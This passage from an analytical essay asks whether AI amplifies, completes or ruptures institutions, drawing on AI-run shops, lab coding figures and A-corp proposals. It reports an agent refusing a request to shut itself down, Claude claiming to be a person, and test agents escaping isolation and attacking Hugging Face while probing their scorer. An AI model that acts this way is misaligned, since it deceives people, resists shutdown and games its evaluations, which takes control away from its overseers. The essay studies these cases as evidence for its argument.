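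Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem, and they could help detect cheating in AI as air samples did with CFCs. Thezvi praises the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. If a company can restrict evaluators' access, its rivals can't fully rely on them to confirm that it isn't cheating.

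### What governments refused to do

Another reason a common rule would have to come from governments is that, according to UA.News, a joint slowdown by competitors might count as an illegal cartel. UA.News also reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be lawful. In its essay of 30 November, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI asks for shared standards so that cautious companies are not at "a competitive disadvantage". That is the third row of the table, though UA.News notes that OpenAI did not say what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the standards.

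President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Two weeks later Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge.

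These are real burdens, and all six companies accepted them. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that found the audits too expensive could weaken them without penalty.

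The accord does say it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Politics may also be changing. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports growing calls for restrictions, the kind of social resistance Jedlička expects, and says the balance of power in Washington will soon shift. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the decision should never have belonged to companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. In his view, regulation determines which uses of a technology make money, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

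Even a strict American law would not bind Chinese developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training. They make verification central because the two sides don't trust each other. The agreement would need to resemble the Montreal Protocol much more than the Biological Weapons Convention. So far the two governments have set up only a hotline for reporting incidents.

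### Control or delay

The pauses refute the strongest claim, that nobody can stop any part of the process. Executives at two leading companies halted expensive work, and in Anthropic's case no incident forced them to. The pauses are much weaker evidence that anyone controls the industry's pace. Anthropic slowed down while it was at or near the front, which is when its February policy allowed it to. The delay is also short enough that rivals could cancel its effect on the industry by continuing their own work.

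Some better evidence will come in January. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If it did so after a rival had released a stronger model, it would be accepting a disadvantage that competition is supposed to make unbearable. But if it resumed as soon as a rival caught up, selection would be the simpler explanation, whatever reasons the company gave.

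Competition explains the companies' behaviour better than it explains the president's. A company a few weeks ahead of its rivals has little room for caution, but the country as a whole may have more. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is a rough upper limit on the lead rather than its usual size. If the lead is at least three months, the United States could slow all its developers by a month or two and stay ahead. Trump may think the lead is shorter, or that any lead is too small to risk. But he chose not to press for a rule binding every American company at once, which no company could impose on its rivals.

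## Whether AI completes the process or breaks with it

People disagree about what AI will do to the institutions that adopt it. *Amplification* is the prediction that AI will make institutions better at what they do and leave people in charge. *Completion* is the prediction that AI will replace the last people in institutions without changing the institutions' direction. *Rupture* is the prediction that institutions will change direction, either because they no longer need people or because AIs bring their own aims.

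Suppose the invented tax office installs software that can do everything its clerks do. If amplification is right, the minister can still change the rate, and a taxpayer with a wrong bill can still find somebody to cancel it. If completion is right, software also drafts the rates, the budget and the minister's speeches. She approves them all, and the office pursues revenue as before. If rupture is right, the office might stop considering whether citizens are healthy and employed because a few AI companies now pay most of the tax, which is the route Kulveit and colleagues describe. Or the software might start to pursue a goal nobody set, such as a high score in its own performance review.

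| | Can people still overrule the AI? | What does the institution pursue? |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Yes | What the people in charge want |
| Completion | Only on paper | What it pursued before |
| Rupture | Less and less | Something else |

Danzig assumes amplification when he worries about what agencies will do with better software, while Land's runaway capital is a form of completion. The predictions are hard to tell apart this early, because all of them are consistent with people staying in charge while AI is too unreliable to replace them. The most useful cases are therefore those where someone has already tried to put an AI in charge.

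### A shop in a lunchroom

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic told Claude that it owned the shop, that it should make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. It couldn't fill the fridge itself, so it paid an hourly fee for workers from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, to do it. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claude.

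The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It briefly claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer.

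Anthropic attributes the losses partly to poor tools and partly to Claude's training as a helpful assistant. If the second explanation is right, the shop is a small example of rupture. Claude was told to make a profit, as most shops aim to, but acted as if its aim was to please people. Warnings about rupture concern much more serious failures than discounts, but the case shows that giving an AI an institution's goal doesn't guarantee that the AI will pursue it.

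In the second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's software now always showed what each item had cost, and Claude had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. The shop mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic thought the required checks were among its most effective changes, and concluded that "bureaucracy matters". This fits amplification and completion, since the procedures that make clerks reliable seem to work on AI too.

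Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, to put pressure on the first. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the new chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It rejected more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that they shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. A human supervisor catches a clerk's mistakes partly because the two have different habits. An office that replaced everyone with copies of one program would lose this protection, so it might behave differently from the old office, whereas the view that AI completes the process assumes it would be the same office with faster parts.

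People still had to step in when the agents made mistakes. The agents were about to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids this. The shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on what to call the chief executive, the shopkeeper announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job itself, and the experimenters had to take the job back from him. Anthropic then lent the system to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists there talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and everything else it had in stock.

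### A shop with a lease and staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop run by a Claude agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports. Luna designed the logo, chose the goods and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna didn't tell them at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI, and it failed to schedule anyone for opening day. The founders had to help with the lease and permits.

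After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the shop "down $62,000" after four months, so one of the two may give the money left as the money lost, or the reverse. The shop's takings roughly matched what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for the AI and were little more than half of five months' rent. Rent and AI together came to about $57,500. On etailment's figures, if the shop had paid for both, it could have spent only about $2,500 on wages and stock. Andon Labs is therefore probably covering some costs itself, which would make the true loss larger than $40,000.

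Luna was a lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop closed for lack of staff. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee said in an interview quoted by Entrepreneur. Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Reports disagree about whether Luna ever warned anyone for being late.

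The company's AI-run café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Willison (2026) reports that its manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas had the kind of knowledge Scott called *metis*.

Luna's kindness may also reduce profits. According to etailment, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson mentioned tests in which more ruthless models earned higher profits. If that holds outside the tests, competition among shops with thin margins would undo the small break in the lunchroom and push AI managers back towards profit, as we would expect if AI completes the process. But the tests may not have counted what a shop loses when a harsh manager makes staff leave.

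One incident sounds more like a break with the process. In a trial with about 25 journalists at *Fortune*, one of them asked an Andon Labs agent to shut itself down and give control back to a person, and it refused. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this gave Petersson pause. The refusal shouldn't worry us much, since whoever runs a shop ought to refuse when a customer tells them to close it. It would matter far more if the order had come from Andon Labs.

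### What the laboratories say about themselves

Writing code is a much easier test for AI than running a shop, because so much shop work is physical. The companies that build AI report that it already does most of their coding. In *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

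OpenAI claimed in *Research Acceleration*, also from September, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, which gain customers and investors if their models look capable. The figures may be accurate, but the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how far it has replaced people. If a team still writes 100 lines a day, as it did before, and Claude adds 400, Claude has written 80 per cent of the code without replacing anybody. The 26 per cent is more relevant, because leading a piece of work includes deciding what to try next.

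An outside test gave a more mixed result. Kirgis and colleagues, in the July 2026 paper *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, gave Claude agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, though they suggest that judging which results are worth having is harder to automate than producing them.

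### More code than finished software

Studies of ordinary programmers show a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One possible reason is that somebody has to review the code. Suppose a team writes and releases 100 changes a week and could review up to 130. If AI raises the number written to 280, the team releases 130, 30 per cent more than before, and 150 unreviewed changes pile up every week. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reported a similar pattern in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes, while the time they spent on reviews rose by 91 per cent.

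Amplification explains a bottleneck like this well, since people still decide what gets released. But the backlog also gives managers a reason to let software review the code. If they do, and releases then jump, people will have given up a decision as well as a chore. Who approves code is therefore a better guide than who writes it to which prediction is proving right.

Large companies are adopting AI faster than they are profiting from it. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Among American firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In August 2026 the economists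 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, employers are starting by hiring fewer young workers.

### How fast institutions change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected slow progress of this sort. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and *diffusion*, in which organisations rearrange their work around the products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to test it, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators.

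Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else alone. They gained a lot once they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work, but this took decades to become common. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, at least where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will increasingly work at specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also expect companies to keep control of AI out of self-interest, because a system that nobody can control is a bad product.

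Petersson expects replacement to come much sooner. In June 2026 he told *Fortune* that AI could already replace people in a vending-machine business, and could do so in perhaps two years at a company like Walmart and perhaps five in health care. He thinks the biggest threat to established companies is new ones with almost no human staff, which would not have to retrain or reorganise anybody. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails.

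Petersson's argument about new companies is good, and the history of electricity partly supports it, because an owner who builds a new factory can choose the new layout from the start. His dates are much less convincing. Andon Labs' profile on Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", so he has an interest in predicting that they will arrive soon. His own shop was losing money when he made this forecast. According to Entrepreneur, by August he had told *The New York Times* that the experiment proved businesses should not give AI full control.

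The laboratories' figures are a better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. If Anthropic's count is right, one company went from almost no AI-written code to mostly AI-written code in little more than a year. But programmers at an AI company can change their own tools without asking a regulator, and can often test quickly whether code works. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they would expect the fewest delays in this setting. In that case, AI companies show how fast adoption can go without institutional obstacles, and comparing them with hospitals shows how much difference the obstacles make.

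Slow adoption also isn't evidence that people will stay in charge permanently. A tax office that hands over one task a year can still have handed over everything after forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for amplification therefore depends more on their claim that supervision will remain a real job than on their claim about speed. Luna's employees, who have to remind their manager of what it has forgotten, give some support to the claim about supervision. So do the reviewers with too much code to check, as long as they still read it before approving it.

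### Companies that AIs would run

A new company with no human staff would still need human beings in formal roles. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, and British law requires every company to have at least one human director. Similarly, Andon Labs formally employs Andon Market's workers, and it promised at the launch that nobody's livelihood would depend "on an AI's judgment alone".

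The law is looser for a limited liability company, an American form of business whose founders can write most of its rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a founder could bind such a company to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes letting AIs run companies openly, under certain conditions. A program can copy itself, merge with others and vanish, so after an accident it may be impossible to tell which AI caused it or who was responsible for that AI. The paper's solution is the *A-corp*, a company that AIs manage and identifiable humans own. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A sale, loan or other official act would have legal effect only with a secure digital certificate, which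 the owner would first give to an AI manager. The manager could then pass limited powers to other programs.

The certificate would let a court trace every act to an owner, who could be liable for harm she could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AIs themselves. They reason that an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so an AI manager that risks losing them in a lawsuit has a motive to obey the law, even if it doesn't care about the law itself. They expect badly organised A-corps to waste their resources and die out. The survivors would be coherent agents whose goals generally match those of their high-level AI managers.

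That last step should worry an owner, because if the company's goals match its managers' goals, they match hers only as long as the managers share them. The A-corp looks like amplification because a human at the top receives the profits. But it could bring about rupture, since selection would favour companies that pursue their managers' goals well, and these need not be any person's goals. Much depends on whether the owner can take the certificate back, and whether she understands the business well enough to know when she should. Weber's monarch was in a similar position, since he had to judge one official's work by another's report.

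The existing rule requiring human directors doesn't solve this either. It guarantees that a person signs the decisions, but not that she could have made them or would notice a bad one. Its main value may be to give one person a strong reason to ask questions, because she can be sued.

### Which prediction fits so far

Amplification fits the evidence of 2025 and 2026 best. People set the laboratories' priorities, decide which code to release, and step in when an AI shopkeeper breaks the law. Nobody in these cases has left an AI to run an important institution unsupervised. But this is limited support, since the other two predictions also expect people to be in charge at this stage. If Anthropic's ratings are sound, its rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months suggests that this stage could be short in some kinds of work.

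The best evidence for rupture is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began in an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had asked for this, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July, by which time it was too late to overrule them.

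Even so, a defender of completion could fairly reply that agents that care more about the scorer than the task may just be repeating an old institutional failure, faster and with more damage. Winner's schools similarly learned to serve the examination instead of education. The agents' aims were new to OpenAI, but they came from the way people train and test such systems. On that reading, AIs pick up their aims from whatever their makers reward rather than bringing them from outside, and Claude seems to have learned to give away metal cubes in the same way.

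A company could better test amplification by planting errors in the work its AI submits for approval and counting how many the human reviewers catch. If they catch fewer each year while approving more, they are only nominally in charge. A harder test is for the board to order something that lowers profits and see whether the company does it. If most large firms failed, that would count heavily against amplification, even if every director were still human.

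It would count against the idea that AI completes the process if AI-run firms kept behaving differently from human-run rivals in the same trade, and survived. One example would be a chain of shops under managers like Luna that stayed lenient and still made money. A more alarming example would be a chain whose managers quietly pursued something of no use to the owners. It would also count against completion if people kept real authority in work that AI could plainly do better and more cheaply, because on that view institutions employ people only for lack of anything better.

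The rupture view is the hardest to refute, since its defenders can always say that the change is still to come. But they also make claims about the near future. If institutions serve people because they need them, institutions that automate first should treat people worse than similar ones that don't, for example by ignoring more complaints or spending less on training. If several years of comparisons showed no difference, that half of the prediction would look doubtful. The other half would look doubtful if incidents like the one in July became rarer while companies gave their agents more to do.
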